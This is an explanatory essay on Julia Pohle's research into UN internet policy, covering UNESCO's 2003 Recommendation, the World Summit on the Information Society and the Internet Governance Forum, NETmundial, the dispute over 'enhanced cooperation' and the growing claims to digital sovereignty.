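# Julia Pohle on the UN's digital agenda: the World Summit on the Information Society, the Internet Governance Forum and the Global Digital Compact

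## Who is Julia Pohle, and what did she find in the UN's first internet policies?

The United Nations has debated internet policy since the mid-1990s, in specialised agencies such as UNESCO (its organisation for education, science and culture), at a world summit held in two parts, and, since 2006, in a yearly forum open to anyone. These bodies mostly produce texts, and none of them runs the internet. In the texts, governments, and sometimes companies and citizens' groups, set out what they think the rules should be. Julia Pohle, a communication scholar in Berlin, has spent much of her career studying how such texts come about.

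Pohle is deputy director of the Centre Marc Bloch, a Franco-German research centre, and project lead at the WZB Berlin Social Science Center. Her author page at Internet Policy Review, *Julia Pohle*, lists among her research fields the history of world communication politics, internet governance, and digital policy in Europe and worldwide. According to *Julia Pohle*, her speaker profile on the 2021 site of the Berlin conference re:publica, she had earlier worked at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris and sat on the steering committee of the Internet Governance Forum Germany, the national counterpart of the UN's yearly forum. These posts gave her access and contacts, but they also mean that she has written about institutions in which she took part.

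Her work relies on a distinction between *multilateral* policymaking, in which governments decide by negotiating with one another, and *multistakeholder* policymaking, in which governments, companies, civil society, academics and technical experts work on it together. UNESCO's General Conference is multilateral. Each member state has one vote, and a publisher or a librarian may lobby and comment but cannot vote. The usual contrast is ICANN, the Californian non-profit that coordinates internet domain names. *The crucial and contested global public good* (2020) describes it as perhaps the most prominent multistakeholder model. At ICANN, companies, engineers and user groups work out policy, and governments mostly advise.

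### The summits in Geneva and Tunis

The International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency, organised the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), which met in Geneva in December 2003 and in Tunis in November 2005. In Geneva, governments adopted a declaration of principles and a plan of action with eleven "action lines", from network infrastructure to media. Pohle (2014) records in *UNESCO and INFOethics* that the plan made UNESCO responsible for the action line on ethics. Governments could not agree on who should oversee the domain name system, which ICANN ran under an arrangement with the US government, so they asked the UN Secretary-General to set up a working group on the question.

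The Tunis summit left ICANN's arrangement in place. In the Tunis Agenda, governments adopted a working definition of internet governance that gave roles to the private sector and civil society as well as to states. They also promised "enhanced cooperation" among governments, a phrase whose meaning they have disputed ever since. In paragraph 72, they asked the Secretary-General to convene a forum for "multi-stakeholder policy dialogue", the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), by the second quarter of 2006.

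Paragraph 72 gives the IGF twelve tasks. Participants are to discuss public policy on the key elements of internet governance, including critical resources such as domain names. They should bring together bodies whose work overlaps, take up questions that no existing body covers, advise on cheaper access in developing countries, and identify emerging issues. On those issues they may, "where appropriate, make recommendations". Under paragraph 77, the forum has no oversight function, takes no part in running the network, and produces no binding results. It first met in Athens in the autumn of 2006.

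By then, UNESCO had spent a decade working on its own internet principles, in a setting where only governments could vote. Pohle's dissertation is about that earlier effort.

### How UNESCO arrived at a position

Pohle (2016), in *Information for All*, asks how some ideas about the "information society" became UNESCO's accepted way of thinking between 1990 and 2003 while others dropped out. Scholars had written a great deal about the years before and after. In the 1970s and early 1980s, developing countries had used UNESCO to demand a New World Information and Communication Order, which would correct the dominance of a few rich countries in news and media. Western opponents thought it would invite censorship. The United States left UNESCO in 1984 and did not return for almost two decades. Hardly anyone had examined what UNESCO's staff and members did about the internet in the meantime.

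Pohle worked from UNESCO's archives, including records that staff had not yet formally deposited, and from interviews with participants. The files held successive drafts, governments' written comments, handwritten minutes and internal emails. For the last of her three cases, she screened more than 140 documents, coded 59 of them into 262 excerpts, and manually compared seven drafts with the adopted text.

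Her method combines two approaches. She takes the "storyline", a condensed account of a problem that people repeat as shorthand, from the political scientist Maarten Hajer's Argumentative Discourse Analysis. She also draws on Actor-Network Theory, mainly as developed by the sociologist Bruno Latour, for its practice of tracing who did what, step by step, and for the idea of an "obligatory passage point", a person or office that everyone else has to go through. A *policy discourse* is the set of shared terms, stories and assumptions through which people define a problem and its acceptable solutions. Combining the two approaches lets Pohle study such a discourse at the stage when its makers were still arguing over it. *Information for All* (2017) is a short German summary of her dissertation, which had won a German prize for communication history. In it, she contrasts this reconstruction with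 the more usual practice of working backwards from a policy's result.

UNESCO's staff wanted a position on the internet that was not purely technical or commercial, and they chose ethics, the subject of the INFOethics conferences of 1997, 1998 and 2000. Speakers discussed online privacy and the exploitation of users' data by companies and governments, years before either became a common worry. Philippe Quéau, who became director of UNESCO's Information and Informatics Division in 1996, was the main force behind the conferences. He held that information was a common good, that governments should protect and enlarge the public domain, and that the copyright exceptions schools and libraries had for printed material should also apply to digital material. He chose many of the speakers for their ideas instead of their nationality, which is unusual at an intergovernmental organisation. In doing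 so he assembled a *discourse coalition*, a group of people who advance the same account of a problem even where their interests differ. After the 2000 conference, a publishers' association complained that only two of the thirty panellists had spoken for rights-holders.

Governments took little part in this work. According to Pohle, their absence allowed the staff to try out ideas that diplomats might have blocked. There was also little at stake, since a conference speaker's proposals don't commit any state.

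Outside experts took the lead on the Information for All Programme, which UNESCO launched in January 2001. The programme replaced two older ones, one for libraries, archives and documentation and one for computing. Specialists from both communities wrote most of its founding documents, which governments commented on and approved. The librarians and archivists secured a place for the preservation of digital records and for "information literacy", the skills people need to use what they can access. They also secured a continuing role for experts on the programme's council. Pohle found less open argument here than at the conferences but longer-lasting effects, because whatever entered the founding documents stayed for as long as the mandate ran. The experts never settled whether the programme should give practical help to poorer countries or deal with the information society as a whole. One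 participant in the consultation, Gareth Grainger, complained that the exercise was "inward looking and does little to translate to useful results".

### The Recommendation, draft by draft

Only the third case required governments to agree formally to a text. UNESCO's *Promotion and use of multilingualism and universal access to cyberspace* (2003), which took six years to negotiate, is a recommendation, a non-binding instrument that the General Conference adopts. UNESCO used the same form much later for the ethics of AI. Pohle (2018) returned to the case in *The Internet as a global good* and classed it among the earliest intergovernmental initiatives in "Internet constitutionalism", roughly the attempt to lay down basic rights and principles for the online world.

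The idea reached UNESCO's Executive Board in autumn 1996, when the secretariat, the organisation's permanent staff, proposed a body of principles for cyberspace. Austria's delegate recalled the quarrel over the New World Information and Communication Order and urged caution. China's government supported the plan because it wanted norms against online material that was violent, pornographic or racist, or that interfered with national sovereignty. In 1997 the General Conference authorised a draft, but only after eight governments had softened the wording of the mandate.

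A rival task force on cyberspace law within the secretariat then tried to take over the drafting and accused Quéau's division of a "neo-communist and libertarian" ideology. Quéau's team ignored the task force and outlasted it. Governments, meanwhile, had given multilingualism a leading place in the project. This helped the project, since France and Canada were leading a popular campaign for cultural diversity at UNESCO and few delegates would speak against minority languages. Pohle could not establish whether anyone had planned the emphasis on multilingualism as a tactic.

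The first internal draft, of August 2000, contained a global "digital tax", but colleagues removed it before any government saw it. Four themes remained, and Pohle's comparison of the drafts shows what happened to each.

| Theme | What the secretariat first proposed | Who objected, and why | What governments adopted in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages | Warnings about the dominance of English; tax rebates and subsidies for multilingual websites; translation software for all | Germany: nobody should be able to use the text against a particular language. Publishers: translation is the author's right | Support for multilingual content and translation tools, with respect for authors' translation rights. No mention of English, no subsidies |
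| Access to networks | Internet access as a "basic human right" and a public utility like water or electricity; cross-subsidies for schools and libraries | Germany, France and Canada: no new rights or utilities. Congo and Indonesia: too costly for poor states. Sweden: prices are for the market | Access as a means of promoting existing human rights and as a "service of public interest"; states should encourage providers to consider lower rates |
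| Public domain | Expansion of the public domain, or "information commons" | France, Iceland and others: the draft mixed up the public domain with protected works | Promotion of material already in the public domain. No "commons", no expansion |
| Copyright | Existing exceptions kept for digital works and, if necessary, extended for distance learning and digital libraries | Publishers, the United States and Sweden: existing treaties already strike the balance. Denmark, Finland and the Netherlands: not UNESCO's business | Exceptions only in "certain special cases", within the treaties of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) |

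Two different objections weighed against describing internet access as a public utility, and the description was dropped. Germany did not want UNESCO to invent human rights. Congo's national commission did not object to the ambition, but pointed out that in some countries the water and electricity did not work either.

Objections over copyright nearly defeated the whole text. In September 2001 the Motion Picture Association of America alerted the US observer at UNESCO with an email that began "HELP!", and two publishers' associations supplied a paragraph-by-paragraph critique. But Paul Uhlir of the US National Academy of Sciences told the State Department that most of the draft matched the traditional US openness with government information. Some of the resistance was commercial lobbying, but some of it was a fair complaint about how the draft defined the public domain. Uhlir found the definition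 so broad that it confused the public domain with public availability. Anyone can read a library book, for example, even if it is still under copyright.

At the General Conference that autumn, 35 member states spoke, and they were so far from agreement that the Director-General, Koïchiro Matsuura, withdrew the draft. Some of the draft's supporters were also annoyed. France accepted its spirit but protested that the secretariat had changed the wording shortly before the meeting. The same conference easily adopted a declaration on cultural diversity, on which governments had worked closely with the staff throughout.

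In March 2002 a meeting of government-nominated experts gave the copyright section to six specialists to rewrite, including representatives of the book and music publishers. In January 2003 the United States, which was still not a member of UNESCO, asked for the whole section to be removed. In response, the Director-General's chief of cabinet settled the remaining wording directly with a senior State Department official, in close cooperation with WIPO. The General Conference adopted the resulting text, which had shrunk from 36 pages to 7, on 15 October 2003 by 62 votes to none. The United States rejoined UNESCO that month.

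The text could require very little of a state. It consists of a preamble, 25 measures and some definitions, and the measures set out what governments "should" do, often only "encourage" or "promote". UNESCO's constitution obliges members to put a recommendation before their competent national authorities and to report on what they have done about it, but not to comply with it. Under the boldest provision to survive the negotiations, states should "recognize and enact the right of universal online access" to records held by governments and other public bodies, but the negotiators added allowances for confidentiality, privacy, national security and intellectual property.

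### Pohle's explanation, and how far it reaches

Pohle traces the result to an uneven division of labour. Most of the issues came from the secretariat, which organised the meetings, wrote the first drafts and merged everyone's comments into the next version. Others therefore had to go through Quéau's division to influence the texts. Outside experts dominated the Information for All Programme but played only a reactive part in the Recommendation. Member states raised almost no new issues in either case, but they replaced the secretariat's framing, which was critical of markets, with a milder one that balanced public and private interests.

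Critics saw "information commons" as a revival of the 1970s agenda from the old dispute over world communication, and the US observer warned UNESCO against "another international fracas" that might delay the American return to the organization. Matsuura had made that return his first priority. In early 2003 he moved Quéau to the field office in Moscow. Most of Pohle's interviewees described the transfer as a concession to the United States, though she found no proof of this in the archives.

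Pohle concludes that day-to-day dealings among these people, and conflicts between their ideas, shaped UNESCO's position far more than abstract interests or overarching power structures did. The evidence is good for the conferences and the Information for All Programme, but the Recommendation fits her conclusion less well. The United States had no vote, yet it influenced the final text more than any member did because UNESCO wanted it to rejoin. That looks a good deal like an overarching power structure. Pohle allows that the small-scale dealings partly mirrored geopolitical priorities, but this seems to understate what she describes. The secretariat's staff did keep all four of their themes in the text, including the copyright section that Washington wanted removed, but they lost control of what the text said about them.

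American opposition was not enough by itself either. In 2005 the United States, which had by then rejoined UNESCO, voted against its binding convention on cultural diversity and lost by 148 to 2. A broad coalition of governments and arts organisations, built up over years, supported that convention. The Recommendation never had such a coalition, and the United States had more influence over it as a non-member than it later had over the convention as a member.

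It is uncertain whether any of Pohle's findings hold beyond UNESCO. She chose it because it is the only UN agency with a clear mandate for communication and information. It also had a bitter history in this field, and the United States was still outside it. Few other UN bodies combine these features. Some of her evidence is also thinner than the rest. She says that high-level bargains left no trace in the files, and several of her judgements about motive rest on email interviews with Divina Frau-Meigs, who was also her co-supervisor. Rainer Kuhlen, who helped to draft the 2001 version, had supported her project in its early stages. She names both openly. Her claims about wording do not depend on them, since anyone can compare the drafts.

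The mechanism Pohle describes is the part of her findings most likely to hold elsewhere. When permanent staff write the first draft and all governments must accept the final one, the staff will have a large say in what the text covers and governments in how much it requires. It is reasonable to expect this in other UN negotiations, but one case cannot show how often it happens. Pohle studied how policy texts were made, not how they were implemented, so her work does not show whether any government changed a law or a budget because of what it adopted in 2003.

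## Do the UN's open forums give non-state participants real influence?

At UNESCO, publishers and librarians could lobby governments but had no vote. The Tunis summit seemed to offer people like them a bigger role, and from 2014 Pohle studied what they got. These studies are smaller than her dissertation, and only one is a research article. The others are a mapping report, two commentaries and an overview for German readers.

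### Mapping the ten-year review

Pohle's 2014 mapping report covers WSIS+10, the ten-year review of the world summit. According to a summary posted by the Internet Democracy Project, an Indian civil society organisation, Pohle set out to record the review's events, who took part and what they contributed, with a particular focus on experts. The International Association for Media and Communication Research funded the work with help from the Open Society Foundations, and she presented it at the association's conference in India in July 2014.

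The Internet Democracy Project's *The WSIS+10 Review* describes several parallel tracks in the review: UNESCO held an event in Paris in February 2013, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) prepared a high-level event for 2014, and the General Assembly planned its own review for 2015. The ITU's preparations alone had six phases. According to ITU's *WSIS+10 High-Level Event*, participants could comment orally or in writing and negotiate text remotely in real time.

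This access was generous, but Brown and Kaspar, who followed the review for two civil society organisations, found it unclear how far, if at all, the General Assembly would take the UNESCO and ITU efforts into account. Pohle presented her report about seventeen months before the Assembly finished, so she could record what experts contributed to the review but not which contributions governments kept. In December 2015, governments negotiated over internet governance until the early morning, as Digital Watch (2021) recounts. They then reaffirmed the Tunis compromise and extended the IGF's mandate, this time by ten years.

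### NETmundial, the meeting and the initiative

While the UN was still arguing about the format of its review, Brazil's government and ICANN organised their own meeting, NETmundial, held in São Paulo on 23 and 24 April 2014. It was meant to produce principles for internet governance and a roadmap for its future. Two earlier events helped bring it about. In December 2012 the ITU held a conference to renegotiate its telecommunication regulations, and the United States, Britain, Sweden, Japan and others refused to sign the result because they objected to a non-binding resolution that could be read as inviting the ITU to take a larger part in internet governance. Some journalists and politicians announced a "Digital Cold War". In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed the mass surveillance programmes of the US National Security Agency, which badly damaged the American claim to stand for internet freedom.

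In *NETmundial*, a commentary published a month before the meeting, Musiani and Pohle (2014) objected to the Cold War label because it divided the world into friends of a free internet and friends of censorship. Many developing countries fitted neither description. They wanted a stronger role for governments because they had little say in the existing institutions and often lacked the companies and citizens' groups that could have spoken for them there. The label also obscured the economic, military and geopolitical interests of those who defended the status quo.

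Musiani and Pohle were just as critical of the multistakeholder model, which its supporters present as a middle way between government control, self-regulation by engineers and outright privatisation. They argued that in practice it often increased the overrepresentation of people from rich Western countries in every stakeholder group.

They blamed three things for the gap between the ideal and the practice. First, the Tunis Agenda had reserved public policy for states and technical matters for companies, although the two could not be separated, and had left civil society an "important role" at community level. Second, the summit had created the IGF without any power to decide, so new committees and conferences kept forming around it. Third, the US Department of Commerce still supervised ICANN's central technical functions while Washington rejected other governments' claims to more influence,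 a position the authors called "almost hypocritical". On 14 March 2014 the department had announced that it would give up this supervision.

They expected NETmundial itself to be a small step. They hoped it would clarify who should do what in the ICANN transition. But they suspected that governments in favour of intergovernmental control would not accept the outcome as common ground, because the whole meeting was based on the rival multistakeholder model.

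About 1,500 people took part in the São Paulo meeting, and many of them praised its openness. But in 2019 Pohle wrote that its documents had bound nobody, that their concrete effects were no longer noticeable, and that the meeting had possibly achieved even less than the IGF. That may be slightly too harsh, because a successor meeting in 2024, NETmundial+10, drew up guidelines for running multistakeholder processes, which Global Partners Digital (2024), a civil society organisation, considered useful. People who already believed in the São Paulo principles have continued to use them, but it is harder to identify a government that changed its policy because of them.

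The *NETmundial Initiative* had little in common with the São Paulo meeting except its name. ICANN and the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee launched it on 6 November 2014, with the World Economic Forum, the organiser of the Davos meetings, as host. The meeting had been a single event with open participation, whereas the initiative was to be a standing body under a coordination council with 20 members and five permanent seats, all filled from the top down. Some critics spoke of a "Security Council of the Internet".

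Pohle collected the objections to the initiative in *Multistakeholderism Unmasked* (2015), a commentary for a fellowship programme. Critics found the selection process opaque and feared that the initiative would weaken the IGF. They suspected ICANN of wanting to expand from managing domain names and IP addresses into general internet policy, and they thought business and political elites were trying to secure a central position for themselves. The Internet Society, which represents much of the technical community, and the JustNet Coalition, a civil society network, declined to take part.

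Pohle's own argument starts from this quarrel. Companies, engineers and activists had usually united against intergovernmental control, which had hidden how different their interests were. Pohle welcomed the quarrel because it exposed the imbalance of voices inside the multistakeholder camp. She gave no figures for that imbalance, and the passage closely follows what she and Musiani had written the year before, so the two commentaries are better treated as a single claim.

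Non-state groups changed an institution in this case by criticising it from outside. According to the commentary, after the protests the initiators backed away from the permanent seats and let stakeholder groups appoint their own representatives.

### What did "enhanced cooperation" mean?

Pohle (2016), in *Multistakeholder governance processes as production sites*, examined a UN group that included non-state members. The group had to settle what governments had meant in Tunis by "enhanced cooperation".

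The Tunis Agenda called for "enhanced cooperation", a process that would enable governments, "on an equal footing", to carry out their roles in international internet policy without interfering in daily technical work. The term comes from European Union law, where it refers to arrangements that let integration proceed at different speeds and depths. The Agenda did not define it or explain how anyone would recognise success. This was deliberate, because diplomats needed a compromise on the role of governments. Pohle quotes Markus Kummer, who later ran the IGF's secretariat, on the term's "creative ambiguity". Governments that wanted a new UN body could read it as a promise of one, while others could cite it in support of more multistakeholder work. The Internet Democracy Project's *Unlocking enhanced cooperation* points out that the term and the IGF together appeased both camps, and the organisers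 could call the summit a success.

In 2012 the General Assembly asked for a working group to resolve this. The group worked under the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD) and met in Geneva four times between May 2013 and May 2014. It had 42 members: 22 from governments and five each from international organisations, business, civil society, and the academic and technical community.

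Pohle followed the group through documents, online observation and interviews, using the same mix of discourse analysis and Actor-Network Theory as in her UNESCO research. She calls such a group a *production site* because its participants produce shared terms, alliances and documents, and rework the rules about who may speak, even when they make no decisions. Policy analysts often compare what went into a process with what came out, but Pohle wanted to know what people did in between. She also treats rules and texts as "actors", in the limited sense that a speaking slot or a thick file of comments changes what everyone else can do.

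Pohle's example is the working group, whose members changed their procedures at the first meeting to admit observers. They provided video streaming and live transcripts, and set aside the last ten minutes of each session for observers' comments. They also ran a public survey, which brought in 69 responses and more than 500 pages of text. A correspondence group made this material usable between meetings, with two civil society observers, Lea Kaspar and Samantha Dickinson, doing most of the work. The survey answers therefore reached the members in categories that these two had shaped. In Pohle's terms, Kaspar and Dickinson had become an obligatory passage point, as Philippe Quéau's division had been at UNESCO.

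It gave them less influence than it had given Quéau. No procedure required the members to reflect the survey in their draft recommendations. Some tried to, but others ignored it and pressed their own or their government's agenda. Few of the 22 governments were active, though Iran's delegate used the right to speak more than most. A government's influence depended partly on whether it sent a specialist from the capital or relied on its regular Geneva diplomats.

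Pohle found that the members did not divide neatly into governments, companies and activists. She identified three discourse coalitions:

- Saudi Arabia's delegate, along with some civil society participants, held that enhanced cooperation did not yet exist, because governments still had no official structure for making internet policy.
- Japan, Finland and members of the technical community and civil society thought that it already existed, above all in the IGF.
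- Brazil and the Association for Progressive Communications, a civil society network, saw some progress but regarded the task as unfinished.

Those at the two extremes would not move, and the group gave up without submitting recommendations.

Pohle nevertheless objects to calling the whole exercise a failure. On some questions, the members moved beyond the choice between a UN body and no change. For instance, they favourably discussed a platform, possibly under the CSTD, where governments could share information and resources. She calls this a "discursive achievement" that a successor group could build on.

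The successor group started in 2016 and ended in 2018, also without agreement. A year later, Pohle used the working group as a symbol of failed mediation between the camps, though she credited it with many new ideas. The two judgements are compatible, since one concerns the talks and the other their result. But if a useful exchange of ideas counts as success, almost any meeting succeeds. The evidence also leans to one side, because the interviews she cites are with Kaspar, Avri Doria and Anja Kovacs, none of whom spoke for a government. Kaspar was also describing a process in which she had a leading part.

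Different decision rules help explain the outcome. UNESCO could adopt its text by vote, but the Geneva group needed consensus, so a few determined members could block any text. The group's open procedures gave outsiders much influence over the discussion but almost none over whether it produced an agreed text. Digital Watch's *Enhanced Cooperation in the Digital Age* summarises a 2025 session in which experts were still debating what "enhanced cooperation" required.

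### Is the IGF losing relevance?

Pohle (2019) asked in *Verliert das Internet Governance Forum an Bedeutung?* whether the IGF was losing its importance, before it met in Germany for the first time in November 2019. The article appeared in *Digitale neue Welt* (2019), an issue of the journal Vereinte Nationen, and draws on existing research, official documents and her long familiarity with the forum.

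Pohle considers the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) one of the few tangible results of the World Summit on the Information Society and the most consistent application of the multistakeholder approach in the UN. Governments and non-state participants discuss a wide range of subjects there as equals. Attendance grew from fewer than 1,500 people in 2006 to more than 3,000 in 2018.

But openness did not lead to balanced participation. Government and non-state participants were at first almost equal in number, but since 2011 at the latest civil society has been by far the largest group. Most participants come from rich Western countries, because taking part requires money and expertise. Governments, however, have a strong role in organising the meeting. They held 38 percent of the seats on the advisory group that set the 2019 programme, and the UN Secretary-General appoints all of its roughly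 50 members. The host government pays most of the costs of the meeting, and the small secretariat depends on donations.

Pohle is more worried that the big technology companies and the bodies that run the internet's technical systems stay away. They show little interest in open-ended discussion, and when they come they tend to defend fixed positions. Engineers already had their own institutions, such as ICANN and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards. The IGF also doesn't negotiate decisions, so its discussions have no immediate consequences for regulation. Many welcomed this freedom from pressure at the start, but by 2019 even supporters of the format were complaining that it was a talking shop.

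Disputes during the IGF's first 13 years made it hard to repair. China, Russia, India, Iran and Saudi Arabia, among others, saw it as a concession to Western norms. After the clash at the ITU in 2012 and a working group that achieved nothing, the General Assembly renewed the IGF in 2015 but gave it neither long-term funding nor the authority to negotiate results. The IGF's weakness left room for alternatives. China has hosted its own World Internet Conference since 2014, with growing business participation and hardly any civil society, and more governments began to regulate at home in the name of digital sovereignty.

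Pohle's answer to the question in the title was broadly yes. The IGF was losing its character as the field's common global event, and the UN was losing influence with it. She still saw a need for such a forum, because she considered global coordination more important than ever as national rules multiplied.

In June 2019 a panel appointed by UN Secretary-General António Guterres and chaired by Melinda Gates and Jack Ma outlined three possible remedies. The first, "IGF Plus", would tie the forum more closely to the Secretary-General's office and add a "policy incubator" to produce usable proposals. The second would rely on loose networks to suggest norms, much as engineers develop standards. The third would treat the internet as a commons, with light UN coordination. Pohle supported an expanded IGF that would monitor existing institutions, mediate between them and make concrete proposals for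 regulation.

### Voelsen and Kleinwächter in defence of open forums

That autumn Daniel Voelsen, of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, argued against this reform in *Das Internet Governance Forum auf dem Prüfstand* (2019). He was answering the general complaint about weak results, not Pohle by name, and thought the complaint rested on inflated expectations. He argued that governments and companies had become so aware of what was at stake in internet policy that voluntary agreement on contested issues was increasingly unlikely, and no forum could change that. The IGF could still give opponents a place to talk without having to decide anything. If its conclusions fed into binding decisions, participants would guard their interests much more carefully and rely more on tactics than on argument. People would also fight harder over who sat on the advisory group.

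The experience of the working group on enhanced cooperation supports Voelsen's argument. The group had to deliver recommendations, and the members at the extremes refused to move from their positions. However, Voelsen reads the IGF's mandate a little too strictly, since it leaves some room for recommendations.

Unlike Pohle, Voelsen also counted the listed speakers at the IGF's workshops in 2018 and 2019. The UN's "Western European and Others" group, which includes the United States, had speakers in more than 80 percent of workshops in both years, while the African group and the Latin American and Caribbean group each had speakers in only about half. This is much better evidence for Pohle's point about Western overrepresentation than anything in her commentaries. Governments had speakers in 37 percent of workshops in 2018 and 44 percent in 2019. This is a problem for Voelsen's own case, because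 a forum without decisions can only help opponents to talk if they attend. He wanted governments to send more people and let them depart from the official line, and he called for secure funding so that poorer countries could act as hosts.

Wolfgang Kleinwächter made a wider case for the multistakeholder approach in his statement to an April 2023 UN consultation on the planned Global Digital Compact, included in CircleID's *UN and the Global Digital Compact* (2023). Kleinwächter, an emeritus professor at Aarhus, is hardly a neutral observer, having sat on ICANN's board and served as special ambassador for the NETmundial Initiative. He argued that no government or company can deal with cybersecurity or AI alone, and that the shared technical infrastructure had kept working through pandemic and war. He also said that the founders had limited the IGF to discussion because they feared that a forum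 with the power to decide would become an "intergovernmental battlefield".

His point about infrastructure fairly answers the claim that multistakeholder governance never works, but it is a weaker defence of the UN's forums, because the people who keep the network running do so through ICANN and the engineers' own organisations. He largely agrees with Pohle about the forums. He said that governments consult non-state participants more often than they used to, but that "consulting" is not "sharing", because no procedure determines how that input affects the final decision.

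Voelsen has a good reply to the charge that the IGF decides nothing, and Kleinwächter gives the historical reason for its design, but neither shows that the absent companies would come back. Voelsen confirms the criticism that participation is unequal, and Kleinwächter's statement does not address it. Money is only part of that problem. At a discussion in Oslo reported in heise online's *Missing Link*, Joyce Chen of APNIC, the body that allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, described twenty years of accumulated "baggage" as a barrier to newcomers, because explaining the background to them takes hours.

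Kleinwächter endorsed one practical way to move non-state participants from being consulted to sharing in the decision. The Swiss government had proposed that they draft the issue papers for the Compact in mixed teams with governments. The first drafts had mattered a great deal at UNESCO, so this was the right stage to involve them.

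## Why does Pohle think digital sovereignty challenges multistakeholder governance?

Mixed drafting teams like those the Swiss proposed can only help if governments still want to share the work. Since about 2019, much of Pohle's research has dealt with governments moving in the opposite direction. More and more of them, including democracies that support multistakeholder governance, justify their digital policies with *digital sovereignty*, the claim that a state, region, group or person should be able to decide for itself about digital technology. A government that claims sovereignty usually claims the right to make the final decision, which conflicts with its role in a multistakeholder body as one participant among several.

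### A political claim more than a legal status

*Digital sovereignty* (2020), by Pohle and the political scientist Thorsten Thiel, describes how sovereignty has, since the sixteenth century, chiefly meant supreme power within a territory and independence from other states. Lawyers can assess whether a state has sovereignty in this sense. Digital sovereignty is harder to test this way, because people who use the term seldom refer to an existing law or instrument and mostly say what ought to happen. Pohle and Thiel therefore treat it as a "discursive practice". Politicians, companies and activists use the term to present a problem as a loss of self-determination, and then to justify the remedy they prefer.

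Pohle and Thiel sort claims to digital sovereignty by whose self-determination is at stake. One example concerning states is "Schengen routing", a Deutsche Telekom proposal to keep data travelling between places in Europe from passing through exchange points elsewhere. It never won enough political support. Governments and companies usually defend such plans as protection against foreign surveillance, but Pohle and Thiel note that they often leave other motives unstated, such as easier access to data for a country's own police and extra revenue for local internet providers.

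Pohle and Thiel's example for the economy is Gaia-X, which France and Germany announced in 2019 as a shared standard to connect small and medium-sized European cloud providers and give customers an alternative to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Critics thought it too ambitious and too state-led. For individuals, they point to a fund that Germany's research ministry set up to help people deal critically with technology and their own data.

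These aims can conflict. A law that makes companies store data domestically may protect a state from foreign intelligence services but expose its citizens to surveillance by their own. Pohle and Thiel warn that measures presented as protecting users can serve security or business interests and restrict privacy or free expression.

The term "digital sovereignty" also appeals to politicians partly because it is vague. In a short essay, *The European Strive for Digital Sovereignty*, Pohle (2023) observes that politicians of every party can attach their own priorities to it. Researchers' definitions also still differ dramatically and mostly concern states, according to *Unpacking Digital Sovereignty* (2026).

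### From one discourse to another

Pohle and Mauro Santaniello, an Italian scholar of internet governance, ask in *From multistakeholderism to digital sovereignty* (2024) whether talk of digital sovereignty is changing how people think the internet should be governed. Their peer-reviewed article uses the discourse coalition framework of Maarten Hajer, whose work Pohle had already used to study UNESCO. Hajer considers a discourse dominant if people have to use its terms to be taken seriously and institutions have begun to work according to it.

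Pohle and Santaniello first trace how the multistakeholder discourse arose and became institutionalized. The multistakeholder approach began in technical coordination, but since the early 2000s it has been the reference model for cross-border internet governance more broadly. Pohle writes elsewhere that the engineers who built the network valued expertise and consensus, and that their way of working became a general model in which the people directly affected by a decision should help make it. In the 1990s, many of these engineers also believed that a borderless network would escape governments altogether, as the activist John Perry Barlow proclaimed in his 1996 "Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace."

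In her 2023 essay, Pohle traces this belief in the idea of a "free and open Internet", which the US government promoted abroad and most European governments supported. The idea stood for free speech and open data flows, and it helped American companies export their hardware, software and content. It did very well by Hajer's tests, because governments in many parts of the world wrote it into their policies and it still influences how bodies such as ICANN run the Internet's infrastructure.

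The second part of the article examines who promoted digital sovereignty, with what stories, and why. China was the first country to develop such an idea, mostly calling it cyber or internet sovereignty, and Russia and other authoritarian states adapted it. Western governments had long worried about the security of their networks, but the term gained momentum in Europe only after Edward Snowden's revelations in 2013. Germany, France and the European Commission became its main advocates there. In July 2020 the German government announced that it wanted to make digital sovereignty a "leitmotiv of European digital policy".

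Pohle explains the European motives by three kinds of dependence that events brought to light:

- **On infrastructure and data flows.** Snowden's revelations made Europeans aware that organisations beyond their influence controlled networks they relied on. Disinformation and the political targeting of voters, for example around the Brexit referendum, added to the alarm.
- **On companies.** Europeans rely on a few platforms, most of them American or Chinese, that control so many points of access that the openness of the underlying protocols counts for little.
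- **On the rivalry between great powers.** Europe's digital development depends on what happens between the United States and China, and European policymakers noticed that unequal development was their problem as well as that of poorer countries.

Pohle and Thiel find the reaction to Snowden slightly paradoxical. He had revealed that a few states and companies held too much control, and other governments responded by demanding more control of their own.

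This explanation is plausible, but Pohle has much less evidence for it than for her findings on UNESCO, where she used drafts and emails to show who had changed which sentence. In the essay she infers what Europeans came to believe from a series of public events, without interviews or coded documents. Her example of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, also fits badly. She presents it as a repercussion of the shift that Snowden set off, but the European Commission proposed it in January 2012, more than a year before his leaks. The leaks may have helped it to pass.

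Pohle and Santaniello argue that digital sovereignty is increasingly challenging the multistakeholder discourse, but they do not claim that it has become the new dominant one. Their title ends with a question mark, and they write of conditions that "could either support or weaken its emergence", which implies that the change is not complete.

Pohle's other texts suggest what might strengthen or weaken the case for autonomy. More conflict between the United States and China would strengthen it, and so would more evidence of the platforms' power. But cutting a country off from foreign networks is expensive, and many people associate sovereignty with control and authority. Pohle shares this last doubt, and in her 2023 essay she calls a democratic vision built on sovereignty "just as aspirational as the original liberal imaginary of the Internet".

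### What "Unthinking Digital Sovereignty" adds

*Unthinking Digital Sovereignty* (Pohle, Nanni and Santaniello, 2025) introduces the journal issue in which the 2024 article appeared. It considers a broader set of countries, which changes the account in two ways.

They identify 2016, not 2013, as the year when the idea's popularity became especially clear. That year, Donald Trump won his first presidential election with a protectionist agenda that included shutting selected Chinese technology companies out of the US market. The EU adopted the GDPR, which also binds companies outside the EU, and China adopted its Cybersecurity Law. On this account, the United States was one of the powers that advanced the idea, although Pohle and Thiel had noted in 2020 that the term itself had mainly negative associations there.

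They also identify many more claimants to digital sovereignty. Emerging powers, private organisations and Indigenous peoples are trying to establish their own versions, and the issue includes articles on India, South Africa, Uganda and Mexico, among others. Western democracies increasingly stress democratic sovereignty, the idea that citizens should be able to shape the digital transformation themselves. This understanding is not generally shared elsewhere.

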